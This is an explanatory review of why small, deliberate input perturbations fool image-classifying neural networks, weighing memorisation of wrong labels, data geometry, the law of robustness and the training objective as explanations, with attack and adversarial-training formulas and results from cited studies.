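# Why small changes fool neural networks: memorisation, data geometry and non-robust features as explanations

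## What are adversarial examples, and what must an explanation account for?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed on purpose so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it but a person would not. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin take a photograph that an 18-layer network correctly labels a peacock. When they add a pattern too faint to see, the network changes its label to "scorpion". Two other equally faint patterns change the label to "Rottweiler" and "toaster". The researchers stress that they did not specially select the photograph and that almost any image would have worked.

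Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace attacks on learned classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got e-mails past linear spam filters by altering the text. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that the best image networks of the day misclassified images after changes nobody could see, and they coined the term "adversarial example". Their numerical search for these changes was slow but reliable, and an image that fooled one network often fooled others. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a much faster attack and a theory of why it works. Many more theories have followed, but Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the mechanism, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires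 solving exponential misalignment*, still call the origins of the phenomenon mysterious.

### Training, attack and defence

A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer. In CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on input x with correct label y.

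Ideally one would choose θ to minimise the population risk, the average loss over the whole distribution D from which images come. Nobody can compute that average, because only a finite sample of n labelled images is to hand. Ordinary training therefore minimises the average loss on the sample, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation (ERM):

- population risk: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ L(θ, x, y) ]
- empirical risk: (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

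*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is very good at finding classifiers with small population risk, but that these classifiers are often vulnerable to small changes in the input. Population risk weights each input by how often it occurs, and a picture of a peacock overlaid with one particular faint pattern almost never occurs. A network can therefore have a tiny population risk and still misclassify inputs very close to nearly every natural image.

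Researchers define a "small" change by setting a perturbation budget ε, the maximum size of the attacker's change δ in a stated norm. The usual choice is the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values running from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, the standard CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. The L2 norm measures Euclidean distance, and L0 counts how many values have changed.

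Most attacks use the machinery of training in reverse. Training computes how the loss varies with the parameters and steps downhill. The attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes how the loss varies with the pixels, and steps uphill. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method does this once, moving each pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

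Projected gradient descent, the stronger attack that Mądry and colleagues favour, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, moves the image back within the perturbation limit if it has gone outside. An attacker who cannot see the model's parameters can build a substitute model, attack that, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

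Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. No one can search every permitted perturbation, so, as Salvatore and colleagues note, a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it. Robust accuracy is commonly measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

The main defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training objective. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, the trainer looks for

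min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice this means attacking the current network on each batch of training images, updating the parameters on the attacked images with their correct labels, and repeating. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that with the usual ten attack steps, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

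The whole debate also draws on the idea that natural images fill very little of the space available to them. Setting the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at random, for example, almost always produces coloured static. According to the manifold assumption, as Serban and colleagues describe it, natural images lie near surfaces of much lower dimension than the full space. Moving along such a surface might rotate or shift a handwritten digit, while crossing to another surface changes which digit it is. The codimension is the dimension of the full space minus that of the surface, and an off-manifold direction is one in which natural data hardly vary. For a single CIFAR-10 class, Salvatore and colleagues estimate a dimension of about 10 by one method and 20 by another. Such estimates tend to be too low when samples are few, but they would have to be many times too low before off-manifold directions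 stopped being the great majority.

### A linear example

The simplest classifier that shows the effect has no hidden layers. For example, it could have d = 3,072 inputs and a weight vector w of length 1 with equal entries, so each entry is 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. The classifier computes the score w · x and picks one class if the score is above some threshold and the other if it is below.

Suppose each input changes by ε = 8/255. If every change has the same sign as that input's weight, each of the 3,072 inputs adds 0.018 × 0.0314 to the score, and the total shift is ε√d ≈ 1.74. If the signs are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is only ε, about 0.03. The two perturbations are the same size in L∞, L2 and L0, but the aligned one shifts the score √d ≈ 55 times as much as a typical random one. This is because the aligned perturbation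 lies entirely along w, while a random vector in high dimension is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand.

Goodfellow and colleagues state the general rule: for n inputs and an average weight magnitude m, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by εmn. The budget per pixel stays fixed while the shift grows with the number of pixels. They tried it on a plain logistic regression, a linear model, that tells handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Under the fast gradient sign attack its error rate rose to 99%. (The budget was 0.25, far larger than 8/255, but the digits are nearly black-and-white and remain easy to read.)

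With equal positive weights, the score is √d times the average brightness of the image, so adding dimensions magnifies ordinary differences between images as much as it magnifies the attack. Two images whose average brightness differs by 0.1 are 5.5 apart in score, and a shift of 1.74 is too small to close that gap. The attack succeeds only where the classes differ along w by very little per pixel, enough to separate natural images but too little to withstand a perturbation within the budget. High dimension therefore explains why aligned perturbations beat random ones, but it doesn't explain why trained networks rely on directions with such thin margins, which is the subject of much of the debate about causes.

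Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for the same reason as linear ones, because they are built from parts that behave almost linearly to make them easy to train. The success of a one-step attack that treats the network as if it were linear is decent but not conclusive evidence for this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test, in which networks were markedly less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. A normal image and its adversarial copy also lay in different linear regions, whereas the strict version of the theory requires them to lie in the same one.

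### The facts to be explained

First, high accuracy on natural images does not protect a network against adversarial examples. The standard CIFAR-10 WideResNet used by Salvatore and colleagues classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 is 0%.

Random noise of the same size rarely changes the network's answer. The survey by Bastounis and colleagues includes a proof that, for linear and quadratic classifiers, resistance to random perturbations exceeds resistance to worst-case ones by a factor proportional to √n, where n is the input dimension. Training on random noise also gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random ±ε noise, the fast attack still produced an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without such training. An explanation therefore can't simply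 be that the network is sensitive to small changes in every direction.

An explanation must also account for transfer. Adversarial examples made for one network can fool networks with different architectures, and even networks that share no training images with it. The networks also tend to make the same mistake. When a deep digit classifier and a simple linear one both misclassified an adversarial image, the linear model gave the deep model's wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Accidents of one training run seem unlikely to produce that. But not all adversarial examples transfer. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) find that at small perturbation budgets, a sizeable share of adversarial examples barely affect retrained copies of the same network. They call these adversarial bugs, and an explanation based only on what networks have in common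 will not account for them.

Adversarial training partly works, but it lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at ε = 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model. Part of such gaps reflects the choice of architecture, but the average adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at this perturbation budget still has a clean accuracy 7.6 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar design.

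Last, people do not fail in the same way, although the contrast is less sharp than the definition suggests. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes fairly strong perturbations that pushed people towards wrong answers when they saw each picture only briefly. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the loss of accuracy at about 10% for exposures of 60 to 70 milliseconds. The same perturbations turned upside down served as a control, so mere blurring is unlikely to have been responsible. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) reports that people can also often guess which label a machine has given to some of the odder kinds of adversarial image, but expresses doubt that anyone could do so for the classic invisible kind.

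With unlimited time, people resist the perturbations that fool ordinary networks, but not always those made against robust networks. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had produced against their best adversarially trained network, and estimated human accuracy at about 90%. They attributed the human errors to images that no longer fit their original labels. By the definition above, those images are not adversarial examples, yet benchmarks count them as the network's errors. Staying within ε only approximates "a person would not notice", and the approximation is worse for robust networks than for ordinary ones.

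### The candidate explanations

Besides linearity, the main families are these:

- Training fits every label in a finite sample, wrong labels included, and bends the boundary between classes close to ordinary images in order to do it.
- The training loss contains no charge for sensitivity to small changes, so any sensitivity that helps to predict labels stays in the network.
- The boundary leans towards the data along off-manifold directions, where natural images place almost no constraint on it, a view that goes back to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016).
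- Robust networks exist, but training misses them for want of data, computing power or the right bias in the search.
- In high dimension almost every point lies near a class boundary whatever the classifier, unless, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes of one line of theory, each class occupies a sufficiently small region.
- Perturbations alter non-robust features, patterns that really do predict the label but that a change within the budget can reverse.
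- Networks store more features than they have dimensions, a condition called superposition, and the attacker exploits the interference between them.

Memorisation and data geometry are separate explanations, though they are often combined in the claim that ERM memorises examples and discards the geometry of the data. Memorisation depends on the training sample being finite. With unlimited fresh images there would be nothing to memorise, and the fragility it causes should fade. The geometry explanation concerns the objective itself, so it would still apply with unlimited data. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, proves a version of it for a simple Gaussian model, in which minimising the population risk leaves the network's sensitivity with a lower bound that does not depend on the size of the dataset.

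To test whether memorisation causes fragility, one keeps the loss fixed, varies the number of examples or the share of wrong labels, and checks whether fragility changes with them. To test whether the training objective causes it, one supplies enough data to rule out memorisation and then changes the loss. Memorisation and fragility can also occur separately. A classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest training image memorises the whole training set, yet it withstands any change to a training image smaller than half the distance to the nearest example of another class. The logistic regression that confused 3s with 7s had too few parameters to memorise much, yet the attack raised its error rate to 99%.

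## Does memorising the training labels make a classifier fragile?

Large datasets contain wrong labels. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that around 3.3% of labels are wrong in the most-cited datasets. A network that fits every training label fits the wrong ones too. If a picture of a cat is labelled as a dog, the network learns to call it a dog. According to the memorisation account of adversarial examples, an attacker who wants another cat picture misclassified then only has to change it slightly, so that it is closer to the mislabelled one.

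Random wrong labels make networks more fragile, both in theory and in experiments. But the mistakes people actually make when labelling images barely reduce a CIFAR-10 network's robustness, and a network trained on the standard labels still fails under attack. So memorisation can add to fragility without being its main source.

### Interpolation and memorisation

Interpolation means fitting the training labels exactly, including any that are wrong. Statisticians used to distrust it. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) quotes a statistics textbook that rejects a method because it might interpolate and "hence is not a reasonable estimate". Today's networks have so many parameters that they often interpolate or come close, and many still predict new data about as well as the best methods known.

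Memorisation concerns one example at a time, and measuring it takes a comparison between two networks. Vitaly Feldman proposed the usual definition, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues set out in *Memorization in deep learning* (2024). For a training algorithm A, a dataset D and an example with image xᵢ and label yᵢ, the memorisation score is

mem(A, D, i) = Pr[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ] − Pr[ f′(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

Here f is a network trained on all of D, f′ is a network trained on D without example i, and the probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. For an ordinary photograph of a truck, the network might give the right label 99% of the time with the photograph in the training set and 98% of the time without it, for a score of 0.01. For a cat labelled "dog", it might answer "dog" 100% of the time with the example and 2% of the time without it, for a score of 0.98, so the network interpolates both examples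 but memorises only the cat.

A correctly labelled but very unusual photograph can also have a high memorisation score. Feldman argued that memorising such photographs improves test accuracy, because the test set contains similar ones. The important case for fragility is an ordinary image with the wrong label, because a network that fits every training label exactly must memorise that label.

### Why wrong labels create adversarial examples

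Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, proved an early version of the argument. They assume that every input has a nonzero chance of being mislabelled and that the classifier interpolates. Let Aₙ be the set of inputs on which the classifier, after n training examples, disagrees with the best possible classifier. For suitable ways of interpolating, the probability that an input falls in Aₙ shrinks to zero as n grows, so the test error approaches the lowest possible value. But for any distance r, once n is large enough, every input is very likely to lie within 2r of Aₙ.

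The proof starts by covering the region where the data lie with finitely many balls of radius r. As training examples accumulate, every ball eventually contains one with a wrong label. An interpolating classifier reproduces that label, so every input in the ball is within 2r of a point that the classifier gets wrong.

The regions where a classifier is wrong can have almost no volume and still be close to every point. One of the interpolation methods that Belkin and colleagues study divides the space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with training examples at the corners, and blends the corner labels linearly inside each simplex. Suppose that one of the d + 1 corners of a simplex in d dimensions has a wrong label. The classifier is wrong wherever that corner carries more than half the weight. This region reaches halfway to the opposite face but fills only 1/2ᵈ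 of the simplex, or 1/1,024 in ten dimensions. A random point will almost never fall inside it, but an attacker who knows the direction only has to move a point a short distance to reach it. Real networks also withstand random noise better than aimed perturbations.

The theorem holds in the limit of unlimited data and gives no sample size. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, supplied one. They suppose that K balls of radius r together contain a share C of the data, that each ball contains only one class, and that each has a probability of at least c/K. Each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. If

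n ≥ (K / ηc) · log(K / δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, a share C or more of all inputs have a point within 2r that the classifier gets wrong. This is true of every classifier that interpolates, whatever its design.

The formula comes from a simple estimate for one ball. If the ball has probability mass m, a given training example falls inside it and has a wrong label with probability ηm. The chance that none of the n examples does so is (1 − ηm)ⁿ, or about exp(−ηnm). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and with η = 1% there would be 500 wrong labels among them:

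| Mass of the ball (m) | Expected wrong labels inside | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.00002 (one training image on average) | 0.01 | 99% |

If all the data lay in balls that each contained 1% of it, practically every image would have a mislabelled training image within the permitted distance. If each ball held only one training image, about 1% of images would. The share of images affected therefore depends on how much data a ball of the permitted size contains.

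### Do the balls hold enough data?

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed the assumption that the data fall into one-class balls of similar mass. In their version one can choose any bounded region of the input space. Let μ be the share of the data in that region, ρ the attacker's budget, and N the number of balls of radius ρ/2 that it takes to cover the region. With

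n ≥ (8N / μη) · log(2N / δ)

training examples, every interpolating classifier has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error within distance ρ of at least μ/4 of all inputs.

The theorem requires an enormous number of training examples, N, which weakens the memorisation account. For MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and a perturbation budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that N would exceed 10⁷⁸⁴. An exact count of the cubes that fill the space gives 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is still impractically large. In experiments, label noise already does visible harm with 50,000 training examples.

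Counting balls in the whole pixel space overestimates N if natural images lie near a surface of some lower dimension k, because N then grows only like (1/ρ)ᵏ. Paleka and Sanyal tested whether the covering theorem could explain the experiments under this assumption. If it could, a budget four times as large should cause the same adversarial error with 4ᵏ times less label noise. For one network on CIFAR-10, adversarial error reached 80% with a budget of 0.001 and 70% label noise, and again with a budget of 0.004 and 10% label noise. The theorem would therefore require 4ᵏ = 7, or k ≈ 1.4, whereas Salvatore and colleagues' estimates of the dimension for a single class were 10 and 20.

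No proof can show that memorising wrong labels makes every classifier fragile on all data, because Paleka and Sanyal give a counterexample. Their data are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. With as many as 1.01ᵈ training examples and any rate of label noise below 100%, there is a classifier that fits every label, including the wrong ones, and is still robust at almost every input. It follows the true rule everywhere except right beside the mislabelled examples. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that hardly any new input falls near one of these examples. For d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion.

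The argument still holds where data clump together. If a small share of the data lies in a cube no wider than the budget, then on the order of 1/η examples from that cube are enough to make all of it vulnerable. This would apply to a photograph with many near-copies in the training set. But for the typical image, fitting wrong labels doesn't force a classifier to be fragile. If trained networks do become fragile by fitting wrong labels, that must be partly due to how they fit them.

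### Experiments with wrong labels

Trained networks do become more fragile when they memorise wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues tested this with just two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to the two images, flipped a share of the labels, and tried to train a small network to fit every label. When the pixel noise was slight, all copies of a digit looked nearly alike, so the network couldn't single out the flipped ones and ended with a high training error and a low adversarial error. When the pixel noise was strong, the network used it to tell the copies apart and fitted the flipped labels. Over a range of label-noise rates, its ordinary test error then stayed close to zero while its adversarial error jumped.

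Two further observations link the damage to the mislabelled examples themselves. When the researchers projected the network's internal representation onto two dimensions, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples. The attack also found far fewer adversarial examples after 20 iterations, when the network had learned only the correctly labelled examples, than after 160, when it had fitted the mislabelled ones too. On the full MNIST dataset, label noise also raised adversarial error sharply, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly.

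This is good evidence of cause and effect, but it doesn't explain why the harm appears with vastly less data than the general theorem requires. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that networks apply the wrong label to a larger region around a mislabelled example than they need to fit it. They imagine data on a horizontal line in a plane. A classifier that switches its answer only in a tiny interval around each mislabelled point is robust. Another classifier could fit the same labels with a T-shaped region whose stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose bar spreads out just above the line. A small step upwards from almost anywhere on the line then leads to the wrong class. Explaining why training would favour such shapes requires understanding its implicit bias, the tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others.

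Random label flips are also a harsh test. Paleka and Sanyal prove that they are nearly as harmful as the worst errors a saboteur could choose, provided that the attacker of the finished classifier can change inputs by twice as much and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. Human labelling errors are milder. In relabelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar benchmark with 100 classes), three people labelled each image and the majority decided, which left about 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong. Paleka and Sanyal trained a 34-layer network until it fitted all of these labels, and did the same with the original labels and with an equal number of random errors. The random errors did more harm than the human ones on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original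 labels.

The likely reason is that people mislabel unusual images. The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images had higher memorisation scores than average, so they resemble little else in the dataset. In the table's terms, they lie in balls with very little mass, where a wrong label puts few other images at risk. Paleka and Sanyal also prove that the location of errors matters in a simple model with a few dense clusters and many sparse ones. If errors occur everywhere, every interpolating classifier is fragile on a substantial share of inputs, but if the same number of errors all fall in the sparse clusters, some interpolating classifier is robust almost everywhere.

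The CIFAR-10 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that memorised label errors are the main cause of fragility. Classifiers trained on the original labels were already fragile, and errors in 9% of the labels barely increased that fragility.

### The law of robustness

Another line of theory deals with how steep a classifier must be. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. If the output is 1 at some image and the Lipschitz constant is L, an attacker has to move the image by at least 1/L to bring the output down to 0. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function with p parameters that fits n noisy labels in d dimensions must satisfy

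Lip(f) ≳ √(nd / p)

where the sign ≳ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Simply fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded, takes about nd. The law rests on three assumptions:

- The labels contain noise. Even the best predictor has a mean squared error of σ² > 0, and the function's error on the training set is lower than σ² by some margin, which is possible only if it has fitted part of the noise.
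- The parameters are of moderate size, and a small change in them makes a small change in the function.
- The inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. Under this condition the values of any function with Lipschitz constant L bunch around their average: the probability of a deviation of t or more is at most 2 · exp(−dt² / 2cL²), for some constant c. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are one example.

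The core of the proof is a counting argument. Let the labels be +1 or −1 at random, and fix a single function with Lipschitz constant L. Its values bunch together, so it can't be near +1 on a large share of the inputs and near −1 on another large share. Its chance of fitting all n labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). The chance that at least one function in a family of N fits them is at most N times this bound, so a fit is likely only if log N is at least about nd/L². For a family with p parameters, log N is roughly p, so p must be at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the law, which is that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

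For CIFAR-10, n = 50,000 and d = 3,072. Leaving constants aside, a network with about 11 million parameters, a common size, must have a Lipschitz constant of at least √(50,000 × 3,072 / 11,000,000) ≈ 3.7 if it fits label noise. Lowering the bound to 1 would take about 154 million parameters.

The figure of 3.7 is a minimum, and a trained network may be far steeper. It applies to the steepest point anywhere in the input space, which need not be near a natural image. It also depends heavily on d: if the relevant dimension is 20 rather than 3,072, the bound falls to 0.3 and no longer constrains anything. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for some such effective dimension, but they call their comparison with real data highly speculative.

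Even with the full pixel dimension, a slope of 3.7 is not very steep. The theorem's inputs have a length of about 1. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an image measured from the average image has a length of roughly 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 14. The standard attack at 8/255 moves the image by 1.74, about an eighth of that length. At a slope of 3.7, this changes the output by less than 0.5, but an output of 1 would have to change by 1 to reach the boundary between the classes. The missing constants could alter the comparison, but the law appears to allow networks that survive the standard attack, even though ordinary training doesn't produce them.

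The law rules out a smooth fit to noise only when the model has too few parameters. Bubeck and Sellke point out that if all training inputs are at least a distance of 1 apart, a smooth function can fit any labels. Such a function is a sum of gentle bumps, one at each training input, with heights yᵢ that can be positive or negative. This takes n(d + 1) parameters, which is why the law is close to the best possible. A large enough model can therefore memorise pure noise and stay smooth, though training may not find such a solution. The law also does not apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise.

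It is uncertain how well the law predicts the size of robust models. For MNIST, with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, Bubeck and Sellke predict 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. This is roughly compatible with Mądry and colleagues' experiments, in which robust accuracy climbed steeply at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising at three million. For ImageNet, a much larger benchmark of photographs, the prediction is at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹. Wu and colleagues object that models with 10⁷ to 10⁸ parameters can already fit ImageNet robustly, and that about 10⁶ are enough for CIFAR-10.

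Wu and colleagues also showed that without isoperimetry, the bound weakens to √(n/p) for any data in a bounded space. For the same CIFAR-10 network, this is only 0.07. They add a bound of order n^(1/d) that applies to every model, however many parameters it has. Intuitively, n points in a bounded d-dimensional space must crowd together as n grows, and noise gives some close neighbours different labels. At the scale of CIFAR-10 this bound is also mild, about 1.7 if d = 20 and practically 1 if d = 3,072. It becomes severe only when the number of examples grows faster than exponentially with the dimension.

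On this result, more data makes a noise-fitting function steeper. Wu and colleagues, like Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, assume that the classifier keeps fitting the noise however many examples there are, but a network of fixed size can't do that indefinitely. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and found that fitting all the labels took wider networks as the training set grew. Once there is too much data for the network's capacity, it has to leave some wrong labels unfitted, so memorisation should fade as the data grow further.

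### Storing everything without being fragile

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training image, can be robust on new images as well as stored ones. Suppose a new image lies at distance a from the closest training image of its own class and at distance b from the closest one of any other class. An attacker who moves the image by ε can increase a and reduce b by at most ε each, so the prediction stays correct as long as ε is less than (b − a)/2. This bound is larger when the classes are widely separated, which increases b, and when training data are plentiful, which reduces a.

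This depends on correct labels. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a mislabelled example's wrong label to every image closer to it than to any other example, so a small change can cause an image near that region to be misclassified. Under Feldman's definition, the rule memorises only the examples whose closest neighbour has a different label. There are hardly any of these when labels are clean and classes are well separated, so the rule memorises almost none of the training examples even though it stores them all. The example shows that storage is harmless, but not whether memorising wrong labels is also harmless.

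Sanyal and colleagues cite an analysis by Yang and colleagues which found that image classes are well separated in the input space, so robust classifiers should exist. Applying the nearest-neighbour rule to raw pixels is not a practical solution, because two photographs of cats can differ more from each other than from a photograph of a truck. Sanyal and colleagues compared this rule with three networks of different widths and depths on an artificial dataset of coloured blobs in the plane. The networks' boundaries were simpler than the rule's and passed much closer to the blobs, and the networks were far less robust.

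They conclude that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. Besides the blobs, they prove a theorem about noise-free data in which every straight boundary that fits the training set is vulnerable at some inputs, while a more complex boundary is not. An experiment on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are sorted into broader groups, also suggests that something other than label errors matters. They trained one 50-layer network on the 100 classes and added up its scores within each group, and trained another on the groups directly. The first had a lower adversarial error at every budget, although no labels had been corrected.

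Relying on stored examples makes some models more robust. Dense Hopfield networks are simple models of memory that start from a corrupted pattern and settle into a nearby stored one. Earlier experiments found them robust when each stored pattern resembled a whole example, and vulnerable when the stored patterns were fragments or features. Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, argues that this is because pushing the network towards a whole, meaningful example does not produce a nonsensical answer, whereas pushing it towards a stored feature can.

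Thériault also analyses a network that reconstructs a hidden pattern from many noisy examples of it. The attacker overwrites part of the network's starting pattern with entries from a single example. In one version, the attack fails if the overwritten share is below α^(1/3) / (α^(1/3) + 1), where α measures the number of examples. The threshold is 32% for α = 0.1 and 50% for α = 1. More examples raise the threshold because together they support the hidden pattern, while the attacker uses only one of them. These networks are very different from image classifiers, so the result is only a reason not to assume that memory makes a network fragile.

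### Turning memorisation down

Researchers can also reduce memorisation in an ordinary network and see whether robustness improves. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) found a way to do this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They give each training image a second, meaningless label chosen at random, from 100,000 possible labels for ImageNet. An extra output layer tries to predict this label from the features computed just before the network's final answer. Only the extra layer learns from the random labels, so they don't affect the rest of the network. Because the random labels are unrelated to what the images show, the layer can succeed only if the features identify individual images. For a network trained on ImageNet in the usual way, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly.

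Next they penalised the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. Memorisation by this measure fell steeply, and at the best setting clean test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%, but robustness hardly changed. Under projected gradient descent with a budget of just 1/255, accuracy rose from 16.6% to 18.0%. The share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack rose from about 25% to 26%. Accuracy under random noise rose by a similar amount, from 25.1% to 26.2%, so the small gain in robustness may reflect a slightly better network overall.

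If memorisation were the main cause of fragility, one would expect a far larger effect than that. But the test is imperfect, because some of the memorisation moved to earlier layers, where the penalty did not apply. The measure of memorisation is also based on features that identify an image, while Feldman's is based on whether the network would get the label wrong without having seen the image. On CIFAR-100 the correlation between the two measures was only 0.08. Still, when the researchers added 10% label noise to ImageNet, the penalty mainly stopped the network from fitting the wrong labels and had little effect on the correct ones, so it does act on the kind of memorisation that the theorems are about.

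A study of batch normalisation offers weak evidence for the opposite view. Batch normalisation is a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network using the average and spread of each batch of training images. In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) flipped some labels in four image datasets and found that networks with batch normalisation fitted the flipped labels faster and more completely than networks without it. They cite earlier studies in which batch normalisation also made networks more vulnerable to attack. Memorisation might link the two effects, but batch normalisation changes so much else about training that their occurring together is little evidence of this.

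### Memorisation and transfer

The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is the hardest thing to explain by memorisation. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 images with the same random labels, changing only the random starting weights. The networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images. On new images they grew increasingly confident but disagreed with one another, and a given image was equally likely to receive any of the ten labels, depending on the starting weights. Twenty networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on new images. It seems that memorising labels fixes a network's behaviour on the training images, while its behaviour elsewhere depends on its random starting weights.

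Attri and Guth did not attack their networks, and a dataset in which every label is random is an extreme case, so their results are only indirect evidence about transfer. Two networks that have fitted the same wrong label share a weak spot at that image, and an attack that moves an input towards it might fool both. But adversarial examples also transfer between networks that have no training images, and therefore no memorised mistakes, in common. Memorisation does not explain why the same perturbed image would fool both of these networks, let alone why both would give it the same wrong label.

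Memorising the training labels may have more to do with the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues identified, which barely affect retrained copies of the same network. Copies trained on the same data fit the same wrong labels, so those labels alone can't explain an attack that works on one copy and not on another. But if networks that memorise the same labels classify the points between the training images differently, some of their errors there would be unique to one network.

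## Does minimising the training loss discard the geometry of the data?

Unlike memorisation, the training objective could cause fragility even with unlimited data, because the loss has no term for how much the network's output changes when an image changes slightly. The loss on each image depends on how well the network predicts that image's label, and it does not compare one image with another.

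That much follows from the formula. It is harder to show that the sensitivity this permits is large enough, and in the right directions, to produce adversarial examples. Rajput's theorem is the most explicit attempt to derive fragility from the objective alone, but it falls well short of showing that, and the experiments published with it mostly test random noise.

### Isolated points

The claim that ERM both memorises examples and discards the geometry of the data is rarely stated in one place. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) comes closest. In its notation, ERM replaces the true distribution of images with an empirical one:

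P_δ(x, y) = (1/n) Σᵢ δ(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ)

Here δ is a spike that puts all its probability on a single point, so all the probability lies on the n training examples, with none between them. The loss therefore constrains the network only at those points, which can lead to overfitting and poor predictions on new data. The formula reflects both halves of the claim, since it treats each example as a separate label to fit and does not record which images are neighbours.

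The remedy in *Beyond Dark Knowledge* is vicinal risk minimisation, which spreads the probability in each spike over a small region around the training example. The network then has to produce suitable outputs throughout that region, which makes it smoother near the data.

This argument is about overfitting and doesn't by itself explain adversarial examples. It also weakens with more data, because new images fill the gaps wherever natural images occur, leaving only gaps in off-manifold directions. An explanation that attributes adversarial examples to the objective itself has to work even when there are no gaps.

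### Rajput's theorem

*Supervised Learning Has a Necessary Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) offers such an explanation. Rajput calls the objective empirical risk minimisation (ERM), but the formula averages the loss over the whole distribution, so the theorem concerns population risk. The proof involves neither a finite sample nor memorisation.

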